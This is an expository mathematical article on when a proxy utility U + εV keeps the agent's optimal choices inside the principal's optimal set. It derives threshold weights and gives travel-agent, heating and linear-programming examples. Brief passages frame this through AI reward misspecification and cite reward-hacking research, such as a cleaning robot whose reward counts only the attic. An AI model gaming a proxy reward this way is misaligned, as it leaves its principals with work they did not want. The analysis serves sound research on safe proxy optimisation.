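# When an agent with slightly different goals still makes choices its principal would call optimal

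## The question: a principal, an agent and a slightly wrong utility

An agent is a person or machine that acts on behalf of a principal, which is a person or group. A traveller who lets a travel agent choose a holiday is a principal, and so is a household that uses a robot to clean. The agent rarely has exactly the same goals as the principal. The travel agent may care a little about commission, and the robot pursues the objective its designers specified, which may differ slightly from what the household wants. Sometimes a small difference does the principal no harm, because the agent still picks an option the principal would call optimal. When this happens is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on the available options as well as the size of the difference.

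Decision theory measures how much someone wants an outcome by a number, its utility. A lottery is an option that yields outcomes with stated probabilities, and its expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each weighted by the outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a person who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and who is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, the lottery has expected utility 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1 = 3/4, so Bangkok has utility 3/4 too. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility.

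A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation it may meet. Because the world is uncertain, a policy yields a probability distribution over outcomes, so we can value it as we would a lottery. The choice set contains the options or policies available in a given decision problem. The optimal set of a utility contains every member of the choice set that maximizes that utility, so it has several members when there are ties.

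Now let U be the principal's utility. The agent maximises a proxy utility

W = U + εV,

where V is some other objective and ε, the weight, is a positive number. Expected values add, so if this equation holds for every outcome it also holds for every lottery and every policy. The question is whether, in a given choice set X,

argmax W ⊆ argmax U,

that is, whether every option in X that is optimal under the proxy is also optimal under the principal's utility. The name for this property here is containment. The word "every" matters, since an agent that maximises W has no reason to favour one of its optimal options over another, and the principal cannot count on luck with the ties. The form U + εV, on the other hand, excludes nothing by itself: any proxy W fits it if one sets ε = 1 and V = W − U. The question gets its content from holding V fixed and asking what happens as ε varies.

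AI researchers have a practical reason to ask this question, because the objectives that they give to AI systems, or that the systems learn from data, only approximate what people want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the designer's true reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) is too complex to codify exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy instead. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe that researchers typically describe several of the failures they worry about as a mismatch between the utility function a system has learned and the one people intended. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a utility function can capture human values, and containment doesn't address that doubt because it takes U as given. Even with U given, some mismatch is close to certain, so it is useful to know when a mismatch is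 harmless. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask, "When is it safe to optimise a proxy?", and containment is one exact sense in which it could be safe.

### Equality, a shared optimum and low regret

Three other properties are easy to mistake for containment. Each row of the table below has two options, a and b, and the weight is 0.1.

| What comes apart | U, V and W of a | U, V and W of b | Optimal under U | Optimal under W |
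|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment without equal optimal sets | 1, 1, 1.1 | 1, 0, 1 | a and b | a |
| A shared optimum without containment | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 10, 1 | a | a and b |
| Low regret without containment | 1, 0, 1 | 0.99, 1, 1.09 | a | b |

Requiring the two optimal sets to be equal is stricter than requiring containment. In the first row, the principal is indifferent between a and b, but the agent also gives some weight to V and so takes only a. The agent's optimal set lacks b, yet the principal loses nothing. Work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards, still often aims for equality. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) study extra rewards that encourage a system to explore, and they want these rewards to leave the set of optimal policies unchanged. They split this aim into two conditions: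 every optimal action must remain optimal, and every suboptimal action must remain suboptimal. The second condition is containment, stated for actions. A principal who needs only one good policy carried out does not need the first.

Requiring a shared optimum is weaker than requiring containment. In the second row, a is still optimal under W, but b ties with it, so an agent that tosses a coin between them picks b, which is worthless to the principal, half the time. Containment guarantees a shared optimum whenever W has an optimum, since any option optimal under W is then also optimal under U. Skalse, Howe and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room is worth 1 to the householder, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the whole house is optimal under both utilities, but cleaning only the attic is also optimal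 under the robot's reward, so containment fails. If we write that reward as U + εV, with ε = 1, then V subtracts 1 each for cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen. At any lower weight, both rooms keep some positive value under W, and the robot has to clean all three. In a finite choice set, there is always a threshold weight below which containment holds.

Regret is the amount of U that the principal loses when the agent's choice replaces an optimal one. Containment means that regret is exactly zero for every option that is optimal under W. Containment fails in the third row, where the agent picks b and the principal loses 0.01, but for most purposes that loss is tolerable. A principal would often settle for low regret, which is much easier to secure because the loss can never exceed ε times the spread of V over the choice set.

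Skalse, Howe and colleagues themselves study a condition on the whole ranking of policies. They call two reward functions hackable if there is a pair of policies that the two functions rank in strictly opposite ways, and unhackable if there is no such pair. Their reason for looking below the top of the ranking is that training is a search, which passes through many policies and may stop before it reaches the best one. Neither condition implies the other, as two variants of the cleaning example show:

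- The rooms are again worth 1 each, and the reward counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. This pair is unhackable. Yet the robot can leave the kitchen dirty and still be optimal under the proxy, so containment fails.
- The attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the reward counts each room as 1. The pair is hackable, because attic plus bedroom beats the kitchen alone by 2 to 1 under the proxy and loses by 2.5 to 3 under the true values. Both utilities nevertheless have cleaning everything as their only optimum, so containment holds.

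Containment is therefore informative about an agent that reaches the maximum of W, but much less so about one that is still learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyzes one way learning can go wrong even though the best output has the highest proxy reward. If a bad output is more likely at the start than the best one, and has a proxy reward above the system's current average but below the maximum, training can stall near the bad output.

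### What a small weight means

Utilities have no natural unit. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant, which mathematicians call a positive affine transformation, changes no choice between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy multiplies the traveller's utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff by 4 and adds 1, which gives 1, 4 and 5 and represents the same preferences.

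The weight ε can therefore be called small only relative to the scales chosen for U and V. Suppose that the travel agent earns a commission on Bangkok only, so that V is 1 for Bangkok and 0 for the other two cities, and let the weight be 0.3. On the first scale Bangkok gets 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.05 against Cardiff's 1, and the traveller goes to Bangkok. On the second scale Bangkok gets 4 + 0.3 = 4.3 against Cardiff's 5, and the traveller goes to Cardiff, although only the units of U have changed. To describe the same travel agent on the second scale, we must multiply the weight by 4 as well, which gives Bangkok 4 + 1.2 = 5.2 and restores the first result. In general, if we multiply U by a and V by c, the weight must become εa/c. With that adjustment, a change of units does not affect how differences in U compare with ε times the corresponding differences in V. There is a further difficulty when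 V is another person's utility, because preferences between lotteries do not by themselves give two people a common unit.

The numerical distance between two utilities is misleading for the same reason. According to *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, a forum post about the mathematics of learning objectives from data, two reward functions can be arbitrarily far apart and rank all policies identically, or arbitrarily close together and rank them in exactly opposite ways. The second case is easy to construct. If any non-constant utility is multiplied by a millionth, the result and its negative are nearly equal everywhere, but the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

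A proxy may also come as a weighted average, (1 − β)U + βV, with β between 0 and 1. This is the same case in different notation. Dividing by the positive number 1 − β changes no ranking and leaves

U + (β/(1 − β))V,

so that ε = β/(1 − β). A β of 0.01 corresponds to a weight of about 0.0101, and a β of one half to a weight of 1. The average looks easier to interpret, since β reads like a share of the agent's concern, but it inherits the whole problem of units. An agent that is "99 per cent aligned" in this sense could be choosing almost entirely by V, if V happens to vary over a much larger range than U.

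### When the weight does not matter

In some cases containment holds at any positive weight. The simplest is a V that is constant over the choice set, since adding the same amount to every option doesn't change the ranking. It may not be obvious that a V is constant in this way. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) covers extra rewards for sequential tasks. One family of these rewards, computed from a "potential" assigned to each state, shifts the value of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount.

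Containment also holds when V is a positive affine transformation of U, V = aU + b with a > 0, because W = (1 + εa)U + εb then ranks all options as U does. If V = −U instead, the proxy is W = (1 − ε)U, which ranks options as the principal does when ε < 1, gives them all the same value when ε = 1, and reverses the principal's ranking when ε > 1.

Any V that rises whenever U rises would do as well for options with certain outcomes, but not for lotteries. On the Alignment Forum, a website for research discussion, Frank_R, in *All of Frank_R's Comments + Replies*, pointed out that a utility and a strictly increasing function of it have the same maxima, and Vanessa Kosoy replied that such a function changes expected values. For example, suppose one option yields U = 3 for certain and another yields U = 0 or U = 5 with equal chances, so the principal prefers the first by 3 to 2.5. If V is the square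 of U, its expected value is 9 for the certain outcome and 12.5 for the lottery. With a weight of 0.2 on V, the proxy gives 4.8 to the certain outcome and 5 to the lottery, so the agent chooses the lottery.

In the last case, V need not resemble U away from the top. Suppose that V reaches its maximum over the choice set at every member of U's optimal set. Each of those members has the highest possible U and V, and so the highest possible W. Any other option that equalled them under W would also need the highest U, so U and W have the same optimal set. By the same argument, containment alone requires only that V reach its maximum at one member of U's optimal set. Kosoy gave an example of this kind in the same exchange. Take a utility with values between 0 and 1 and an action that the optimal policy never takes, and set the utility of everything that follows that action to zero. The change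 can only lower the value of other policies, so the old optimum is still optimal, however good or bad the outcomes after the untaken action were before.

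## Finitely many options: how small the added objective must be

When V is maximized only outside the principal's optimal set, the agent's choice is still optimal for the principal only if the weight on V is small enough. In a finite choice set, such a positive weight always exists, and a simple formula gives the exact limit.

### The threshold weight

Let U* be the highest value of U in a finite choice set X, let S be the principal's optimal set, and let V_S be the highest value of V within S. Every option x outside S falls short of U* by a positive amount, U* − U(x). We call the smallest of these shortfalls the gap.

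All members of S have the same U, so the member that does best under W is one with V = V_S. Call it s. Containment fails exactly when some x outside S does at least as well as s under W:

U(x) + εV(x) ≥ U* + εV_S.

Rearranging gives

ε(V(x) − V_S) ≥ U* − U(x).

The right-hand side is what the principal loses if the agent takes x instead of s, and it is positive. If V(x) is no higher than V_S, the left-hand side is zero or negative, so x cannot catch up with s at any weight. If V(x) is higher than V_S, we can divide by the difference, and x catches up as soon as ε reaches (U* − U(x)) / (V(x) − V_S). The threshold weight is the smallest of these ratios:

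ε* = min (U* − U(x)) / (V(x) − V_S), taken over all x outside S with V(x) > V_S.

ε* is positive because it is the smallest of finitely many positive ratios. If no option outside S has V above V_S, there are no ratios and ε* is infinite. In that case V reaches its maximum at a member of S. For finite choice sets, this condition is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for containment at every weight.

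Containment holds at every weight below ε*. At ε*, it fails because at least one option outside S ties with s, although s is still optimal under W. Above ε*, some option outside S strictly beats s, so no member of S is optimal under W. Raising ε further cannot restore containment, because any option outside S that beats s at one weight also beats it at every higher weight.

The proof also shows that, below the threshold, the agent takes the options in S with the highest V, because it chooses within S and U is constant there. V therefore acts as a tie-breaker among the options that the principal likes best. A ranking that uses a second criterion only to break ties in the first is called lexicographic, after the way dictionaries order words. Emelichev and Kravtsov (1995), in *Lexicographic optima in the multicriteria discrete optimization problem*, proved more generally that on a finite set,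 maximising a suitable weighted sum of the criteria can produce any lexicographic optimum, however many criteria there are. The tie-breaking result concerns only the top of the ranking. Further down, an option with a lower U may overtake one with a higher U at weights well below ε*.

### A worked example

Suppose a travel agent can book one of four trips. U is the trip's value to the traveller and V is the commission. The table gives W at four weights.

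| Trip | U | V | W at 0.1 | W at 0.2 | W at 0.3 | W at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 3 | 10.3 | 10.6 | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 9.8 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 13 |
| D | 4 | 20 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 14 |

The traveller's optimal set is A and B, so U* = 10 and V_S = 3. The ratio is (10 − 9)/(8 − 3) = 0.2 for C and (10 − 4)/(20 − 3) ≈ 0.35 for D, so ε* is the smaller value, 0.2. At a weight of 0.1, the agent books B, which is optimal for the traveller. At 0.2, B and C tie. At 0.3, the agent books C and the traveller loses 1. C and D tie at 5/12, so at 0.5 the agent books D and the traveller loses 6.

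A higher weight never leads the agent to an option that is better for the principal. Suppose x is optimal under W at one weight and y at a higher one. Then x does at least as well as y at the lower weight, and y at least as well as x at the higher weight. Adding the two inequalities cancels U and leaves V(y) ≥ V(x). Substituting this into the first inequality gives U(x) ≥ U(y).

The gap alone does not determine the threshold. If the commission on D were 40 instead of 20, D's ratio would fall to 6/37, about 0.16, and D would set the threshold even though C is much closer to the best trips in U. The traveller's loss would jump from 0 to 6 as the weight passed 0.16. Someone who knows only the gap and the range of V can compute a safe weight, because no ratio can be smaller than the gap divided by the difference between the highest V and V_S. In the original example this bound is 1/17, or about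 0.06, less than a third of the true threshold.

Ties for the best option help the principal. Without B, A would be the only best trip, V_S would be 0, and C's ratio would be 1/8. The threshold would fall from 0.2 to 0.125, because the agent could no longer earn any commission without harming the traveller.

### The same idea in optimisation theory

Researchers in optimisation study how far a problem's data can change before its solution changes. *Stability Measure of Multicriteria Integer Linear Programming Problem* (Emelichev and Bukhtoyarov, 2022) considers finite sets of options in which each option is a list of whole numbers, such as how many units of each good to ship. An option's score is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by a coefficient, and there may be several such scores. The paper defines the stability radius as the limit up to which errors in the coefficients cannot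 make a new option optimal. This is containment, but it must hold for every error up to a given size, whereas ε* concerns a single V.

Their formulas have the same structure as ε*. In the simplest case, there is one score, one best option and only yes-or-no choices, and every coefficient may be wrong by up to the same amount. The stability radius is then the smallest ratio, over all rivals, of the rival's shortfall to the number of choices in which it differs from the best option. For example, suppose the fastest route to work takes 30 minutes, the only alternative takes 34, and eight stretches of road belong to one route but not the other. The radius is 4/8, or half a minute. If the estimate for each stretch is wrong by less than that, the 30-minute route is still the fastest. The denominator is the largest advantage that errors of up to 1 in each coefficient can give the rival, just as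 V(x) − V_S is the advantage that one particular V gives x.

Emelichev and Bukhtoyarov also show that the radius cannot exceed the size of the coefficients unless every option is already optimal. An error equal and opposite to the coefficients would give every option a score of zero, making them all optimal. Adding V = −U with a weight of 1 has the same effect.

Another definition requires one particular solution to stay optimal. *On the Calculation of the Stability Radius*, by Sotskov, Wagelmans and Werner, applies it to factory schedules and calculates how much the processing times can change before a given schedule stops being the best. The two definitions can give different results when there are ties. Trip A stops being optimal at any positive weight, because B has the same U and a higher V, but containment holds up to a weight of 0.2.

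### Large choice sets

The threshold is always positive in a finite set, but it can be tiny. Suppose there are N options, and we draw the U of each one independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The N values cut the interval into N + 1 pieces, which by symmetry all have the same expected length. The gap is the piece between the highest and second-highest values, so its expected size is 1/(N + 1). This is about 0.09 for 10 options and about 0.000001 for one million.

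The threshold shrinks at the same rate if V is also random, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Let v be the value of V at the best option. A rival overtakes the best option at weight ε if its shortfall in U is less than ε times its advantage in V. Such rivals lie in a triangle of area ε(1 − v)²/2 on a graph of shortfall against V, so a large set of N options contains about Nε(1 − v)²/2 of them on average. The probability that there are none is roughly exp(−Nε(1 − v)²/2). Averaging this over v gives the probability of containment, which falls to one half when ε is about 6/N.

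With a million options, the median threshold is about 0.000006. Even a weight as small as 0.001 would preserve containment only about 4 per cent of the time, although the loss could never exceed ε times the spread of V, which is 0.001 here. Exact optimality is fragile in large sets because they contain many options that are almost as good as the best one.

The assumption of independence is pessimistic for many practical problems. Twenty yes-or-no decisions allow 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million, but if the value of a combination is the sum of the values of its parts, only 20 numbers determine all the totals. Beier and Vöcking, in *Typical Properties of Winners and Losers in Discrete Optimization*, analyse problems of this type, in which arbitrary rules may exclude some combinations. If the values of n parts are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, their result implies that the gap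 between the best and second-best combination is at least δ/(2n) with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 20 and δ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.0025 with at least 90 per cent probability. This is 1/8000 of the largest possible total, 20, which is still small but more than a hundred times the millionth we would expect from independent options.

Beier and Vöcking build on a surprising older result by Mulmuley, Vazirani and Vazirani. If we draw the value of each of the n parts at random from the whole numbers 1 to 2n, the best combination is unique with a probability of at least one half. For n = 20, about a million combinations share the 801 possible totals from 0 to 800, so a huge number of them must tie, but usually not for the highest total.

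Their bound also helps explain why rounding is usually harmless. Rounding the values of the parts adds a small error to each total, and this error plays the role of εV. If we cut off each of the 20 values after 13 binary digits, the difference between two totals changes by less than 20/2¹³, or about 0.0024, which is too little to close a gap of 0.0025.

The bound does not cover problems in which the rule that excludes combinations depends on the same random numbers as the objective. Beier and Vöcking give the example of filling a bag as full as possible without exceeding a weight limit. Many selections come extremely close to the limit, and George Lueker proved that the gap in this problem shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each added item.

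A large set of options can also have a large gap if the principal's utility takes only a few values. If a householder cares only about how many rooms the robot cleans, different values of U are at least 1 apart, no matter how many ways the robot can move around the house.

### Infinite choice sets

The proof of a positive threshold used finiteness to show that the smallest ratio is positive, but some infinite sets also have a positive threshold. An important example is the set of all lotteries over finitely many options, which is what an agent chooses from if it can pick at random.

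Letting the agent randomise leaves ε* unchanged. The expected W of a lottery is a weighted average, so it equals the highest value only if every option in the lottery has that value. An optimal lottery therefore mixes only options that are themselves optimal under W. If all the options that are optimal under W are in S, any such lottery has an expected U of U* and is optimal for the principal too. If one of them is outside S, choosing it with certainty is a lottery that is optimal under W but not for the principal, so containment fails for lotteries as well.

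Lotteries leave no gap between the best expected U and the rest, but the ratio of the principal's loss in U to the agent's gain in V stays the same. If the travel agent books C with probability q and B otherwise, the expected U is 10 − q, which can be as close to 10 as we like. The expected V is 3 + 5q, so the ratio is q/(5q) = 0.2 for every positive q. This argument applies to lotteries over one fixed list of options. A weight that has to work for many different lists at once raises a separate problem.

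A countable set, whose members we can number 0, 1, 2 and so on, may have no positive threshold. Let option 0 have U = 1 and V = 0, and let each option n from 1 upwards have

U = 1 − 1/n² and V = 1/n.

The principal's only optimal choice is option 0. The ratio for option n is (1/n²)/(1/n) = 1/n, which is always positive but comes arbitrarily close to zero as n grows. At any positive weight ε, every option with n greater than 1/ε has W above 1, so it beats option 0. W has a maximum because it falls back towards 1 for large n, and the agent picks an option near n = 2/ε. Containment therefore fails for every positive ε. At a weight of 0.1, for instance, the agent picks option 20, where U is 0.9975 and W is 1.0025, so the principal loses 0.0025. In general the loss is about ε²/4, which becomes very small as the weight is reduced but never reaches zero.

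An infinite set has a positive threshold if U has an optimum with a positive gap and V is bounded. Let g be the gap and let R be the amount by which V can exceed V_S. If R is zero, no option outside S matches the best option in S at any weight. Otherwise every ratio is at least g/R, so containment holds at any weight below g/R. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the lotteries show. Mangasarian and Meyer (1979) proved in *Nonlinear Perturbation of Linear Programs* that linear programs also have a positive threshold under suitable conditions.

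A positive gap is not enough if V is unbounded. Suppose option 0 has U = 1 and V = 0, while each option n ≥ 1 has U = 0 and V = n. The gap is 1, but W has no maximum for any positive weight on V. Containment then holds only because no option is optimal under W, and an agent that keeps looking for a higher W will end up with an option that is worthless to the principal.

### Are real choice sets always finite?

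A real agent has finite memory, finitely many control settings and limited time to act, so its choice set is finite and has a positive threshold. But that threshold may be far below any error one could hope to achieve, so the infinite examples may still be relevant.

Suppose an agent controls the heating in a house and the principal's ideal temperature is 20 degrees. Let U be minus the square of the deviation from 20, and let V rise by 1 with every degree, perhaps because the agent earns money from the heat it sells. If the thermostat moves in steps of h degrees, a setting k steps too warm lowers U by (kh)² and raises V by kh, so the ratio of loss to gain is kh. The smallest ratio, at one step too warm, is h, so the threshold equals the step size. It is 0.5 for half-degree steps and 0.001 for steps of a thousandth of a degree. Both choice sets are finite, but finer control lowers the threshold.

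Errors also enter through measurement. If the agent's estimate of each option's utility may be wrong by up to e in either direction, it can overrate a rival by e and underrate the best option by e. To rule out a bad choice, 2e must therefore be less than the gap. With a million independent options, that requires an accuracy of about half a millionth. If each measurement of an option's utility has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging ten billion measurements per option would reduce the standard deviation to one millionth, which is still too large. Even without an added objective, finding the best option from noisy data is a statistical problem, and *Winners with Confidence* (Zhang, Lee and Lei, 2024) develops a test for it that allows for many ties. In factories, planners have to account for imprecise equipment, rounding errors, machine breakdowns and additional jobs,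 according to Sotskov and colleagues.

Ordinary software may fail to register differences at a similar scale. The documentation for Gurobi, an optimisation program, advises against giving an objective a weight below one millionth, because its contribution may then be smaller than the program's tolerances and have no effect. An agent built on such software might therefore ignore V at these weights. That would protect the principal from V, but with a million independent options the expected gap under U is also about one millionth, so the program might fail to distinguish the best option from the second best.

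The principal can sometimes raise the threshold by giving the agent a coarser choice. Sotskov and colleagues observe that planners often need to know only the best order of operations on each machine, and that this order is more stable than the exact starting times. In their example with two jobs and two machines, only five orders are possible. If every operation starts as early as it can, the best order finishes after 90 units of time and the next best after 110. An agent that chooses only the order therefore faces a gap of 20 between the best option and the next best. If it also chose the starting times, there would be no gap, because it could delay the last operation by any small amount. More generally, removing options that are not optimal for the principal can raise the threshold but never lower it. Removing one of several tied best options can lower it, as the loss of trip B did.

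## Continuous choice sets: when any added objective moves the optimum

In a continuous choice set, such as the positions of a smooth dial or the ways to divide a sum of money, some options lie as close as we like to the principal's best one. If the ratio of U lost to V gained shrinks to zero near the best option, as it did in the countable set, containment fails at every positive weight. Whether this happens depends on how fast U falls and V rises as the agent moves slightly away from the principal's optimum.

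### Smooth and sharp peaks

In the heating example, the threshold equalled the step size of the thermostat, so a dial without steps has no positive threshold. Let x be the number of degrees above 20, so that U = −x² and V = x. Then

W = −x² + εx = ε²/4 − (x − ε/2)²,

which is highest at x = ε/2. The principal loses ε²/4. At a weight of 0.1, the agent heats the house to 20.05 degrees and the principal loses 0.0025. A smaller weight brings the temperature closer to 20, but only a weight of zero brings it all the way.

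The agent moves away from 20 degrees because a very small deviation barely lowers U. More generally, a smooth U has a slope of zero at a peak inside the choice set. If V has a non-zero slope there, the slope of W is ε times that slope, so W must peak somewhere else, however small ε is.

Suppose instead that the principal's loss is proportional to the deviation, U = −|x|. Each degree above 20 lowers U by 1 and adds ε to W through V, so the agent keeps the house at exactly 20 degrees whenever ε is below 1. When ε equals 1, the agent is indifferent between 20 degrees and any higher temperature, and when ε is above 1, it turns the heat up as far as it can. Comfort probably behaves more like −x², since people hardly notice a tenth of a degree. A contract with a fixed penalty per degree would give the principal's utility a sharp peak like that of −|x|.

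### Corners and curved edges

The shape of the choice set can have the same effect when U has no peak of its own. Let each option be a point (x₁, x₂), with U = x₁ and V = x₂. The choice set is a regular polygon with n sides, centred on the origin, with one corner at (1, 0). That corner is the principal's only optimum. Every point of the polygon is a weighted average of its corners, so the threshold depends only on the corners, as with lotteries.

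The next corner up is at (cos(2π/n), sin(2π/n)). Moving there lowers the principal's objective by 1 − cos(2π/n) and raises V by sin(2π/n), so the ratio of the loss to the gain is tan(π/n). The ratio is higher for corners further round, so containment holds at every weight below tan(π/n), which is 0.577 for a hexagon and 0.031 for a polygon with 100 sides.

As n grows, the polygon approaches a disc of radius 1 and the threshold approaches zero. On the disc, W = x₁ + εx₂ is highest at (1, ε)/√(1 + ε²), the edge point in the direction (1, ε). This point differs from (1, 0) for every ε > 0, because each point on the disc's edge is best for only one direction. A corner of the hexagon is best for all directions up to 30 degrees either side.

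On the disc, however, the principal loses little when containment fails. At a weight of 0.1, the agent picks a point with x₁ of about 0.995, so the principal loses about 0.005. In the polygon with 100 sides, the agent with the same weight picks a corner two away from the principal's optimum, and the principal loses 0.0079.

Some added objectives leave the disc's optimum in place. For example, V = x₂² has zero slope along the edge at (1, 0). On the edge, W equals x₁ + ε(1 − x₁²), which increases up to x₁ = 1 if ε is at most 1/2, so containment holds up to that weight. An added objective is certain to move the optimum only if its slope along the edge is nonzero at the optimum.

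### Linear programs

A linear program maximises a linear utility over a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. For example, a factory may earn a fixed profit per unit of each product and have limited labour and materials. The choice set has flat sides, like the polygon. Mangasarian and Meyer proved that in linear programs, containment holds at small weights for a wide range of added objectives, including curved ones. They minimise a linear function plus a small added term. Changing the signs of both gives U and V, and makes their convex functions concave.

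Their proof compares two rates. In a linear program, there is a positive number α such that U falls by at least α for every unit of distance from the principal's optimal set S. Suppose that V rises by at most K per unit of distance. Take any option x outside S, let m be the nearest member of S and let d be the distance between them. Then

W(x) − W(m) ≤ εKd − αd.

The right-hand side is negative if ε is less than α/K, so x cannot be optimal under W. In the hexagon, U falls by at least 0.5 per unit of distance and V rises by at most 1. The proof therefore guarantees containment for ε below 0.5, a little less than the true threshold of 0.577.

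The theorem itself, the fourth in their paper, doesn't need V to obey this limit everywhere. It requires that V have a maximum within S and that U + εV have an upper bound on the choice set for at least one positive weight. One of three further conditions must also hold:

- Near S, V exceeds its value at the nearest member of S by at most K times the distance, for some fixed K. This is a Lipschitz condition.
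- V is concave on an open convex region that contains the choice set, which means that the region extends at least slightly beyond it on every side.
- V has continuous first derivatives around the choice set, and S is closed and bounded.

Then every option that is optimal under W belongs to S, provided the weight is small enough.

Mangasarian and Meyer show with an example why the Lipschitz condition matters. Their minimisation problem has the added term −√x. Restated as maximisation over x ≥ 0, it has U = −x and V = √x. The principal's optimum is a sharp peak at x = 0, since U falls at a constant rate from there. But √x rises infinitely steeply at 0, so no Lipschitz constant K is large enough. The agent's objective W = ε√x − x is highest at x = ε²/4, so any positive weight ε moves the optimum away from 0. Although √x is concave, this doesn't guarantee the Lipschitz condition here, because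 no concave function with finite values extends √x below zero.

The loss of ε²/4 is the same as in the heating example because the smooth peak there and the infinitely steep V here are the same problem in different coordinates. If we write x = y², the utilities become −y² and y, as they were for the thermostat. The ratio of lost U to gained V does not depend on the coordinates, so it is a better guide than the shape of either function alone.

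A second example from the same paper shows why the third condition requires S to be bounded. Let x₁ be at least 1 and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, with U = −x₂ and V = x₁x₂ − x₁³x₂². The principal's optimal set S consists of all options with x₂ = 0, and U and V are both zero there. But V rises more steeply away from S as x₁ grows. At a weight of 0.1, W is about 0.0003 at the option (20, 0.000625), compared with zero everywhere in S. At every smaller positive weight, some option outside S also has a higher W than every option in S.

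### The threshold for a curved V

When V is concave and smooth and the choice set is a polytope (a bounded set with flat sides), the threshold formula for finite sets needs only one change. Let x* be the member of S with the highest V. Since W is concave, x* is optimal under W unless W starts to rise as the agent moves from x* towards some corner. For each corner outside S, we therefore divide the loss in U by the gain V would make over the whole distance if it kept its initial slope. The smallest positive ratio is the threshold.

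González-Sanz and Nutz (2024), in *Quantitative Convergence of Quadratically Regularized Linear Programs*, prove this formula for a V equal to minus the squared distance from the origin. In their simplest example, the agent picks x between 0 and 1, with U = x and V = −x². Moving from 1 to 0 lowers U by 1 and would raise V by 2 if V kept the slope it has at x = 1, so the threshold is 1/2. When the weight ε on V is above 1/2, the agent picks x = 1/(2ε). The principal's loss therefore grows gradually from zero, whereas the travel agent's client lost a whole unit as soon as the weight passed the threshold.

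The same method applies in many dimensions. Suppose an agent sets n dials, each between −1 and 1. U is the sum of the settings, each multiplied by a coefficient drawn from the standard normal distribution, and V is minus half the sum of the squared settings, so the agent slightly prefers moderate positions. The principal wants every dial at one end or the other. The dial whose coefficient has the smallest absolute value moves first, and that absolute value is the threshold. The threshold averages about 1.25/n for large n, or 0.0125 for 100 dials.

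*Average-case thresholds for exact regularization of linear programs* (Friedlander, Kubal and colleagues, 2025) covers such random problems in general. For these dials, they prove that the average threshold is at least 1/(4n), a bound that shrinks with n at the same rate as the true average. González-Sanz and Nutz also derive a safe weight from the size of the choice set and the gap between the best corner and the next best. According to Friedlander and colleagues, that estimate is too low here by a factor proportional to n.

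### A necessary and sufficient condition

Friedlander and Tseng (2006), in *Exact Regularization of Convex Programs*, settle the question for a much larger class of problems. The choice set must be closed and convex, so that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and U and V must be concave functions with finite values everywhere. They also assume that U has a maximum, that V has an upper bound on the choice set, and that the members of S where V exceeds any given level form a bounded set. Their condition takes four steps to state:

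1. Solve the principal's problem. This gives the highest utility U* and the optimal set S.
2. Solve the selection problem, which is to maximise V among the options with U(x) ≥ U*. These options are the members of S, so the solutions are the options in S with the highest V, V_S.
3. Replace the requirement U(x) ≥ U* with a price. The agent may now choose any option but pays μ for each unit of U that the principal loses. A Lagrange multiplier is a price at which leaving S brings no benefit, so that V(x) − μ(U* − U(x)) ≤ V_S for every option x. Let μ* be the lowest such price.
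4. Divide by μ, if it is positive, and rearrange. The inequality becomes U(x) + V(x)/μ ≤ U* + V_S/μ, which means that the solutions of the selection problem are optimal under W when the weight is 1/μ.

Friedlander and Tseng prove that a positive threshold exists if and only if the selection problem has a Lagrange multiplier μ*. The agent's optimal set is then exactly the solution set of the selection problem at every positive weight below 1/μ*, or at every positive weight if μ* is zero. If no multiplier exists, containment fails at every positive weight.

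Since μ* is the highest ratio of gained V to lost U, 1/μ* is the threshold weight from the finite case. In the heating example, overheating by x degrees raises V by x and lowers U by x², so the penalty per unit of lost U must be at least 1/x for every positive x. No finite penalty is large enough, because 1/x grows without limit as x approaches zero.

At a weight of exactly 1/μ*, containment can fail because of a tie. In an example from the paper, the agent chooses x ≥ 0, with U = −x and V = −|x − 1|. As x rises from 0 to 1, U falls and V rises at the same rate, so μ* = 1. At a weight of 1, every x from 0 to 1 is optimal under W, although the principal's only optimum is 0.

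A multiplier always exists when U is linear and the choice set has flat sides. Friedlander and Tseng use a cone to show that a linear U is not enough on its own. The cone is the set of points (x₁, x₂, x₃) with x₁² ≤ x₂x₃, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₃ ≥ 0. Its sides are curved. At x₂ = 1, for example, the boundary is the parabola x₃ = x₁². Let U = −x₃ and V = −|x₁ − 1| − |x₂ − 1| − |x₃|.

The principal wants x₃ = 0, which forces x₁ to be 0 as well. Among these options V is highest at (0, 1, 0). The agent wants x₁ closer to 1, and when it raises x₁ by a small amount s along the parabola, the principal loses only s². At a weight ε the agent chooses x₁ = ε/(2(1 + ε)), and the principal loses x₁², which is about 0.002 when ε = 0.1. Replacing the absolute values in V with squares makes V smooth, but containment still fails at every positive weight.

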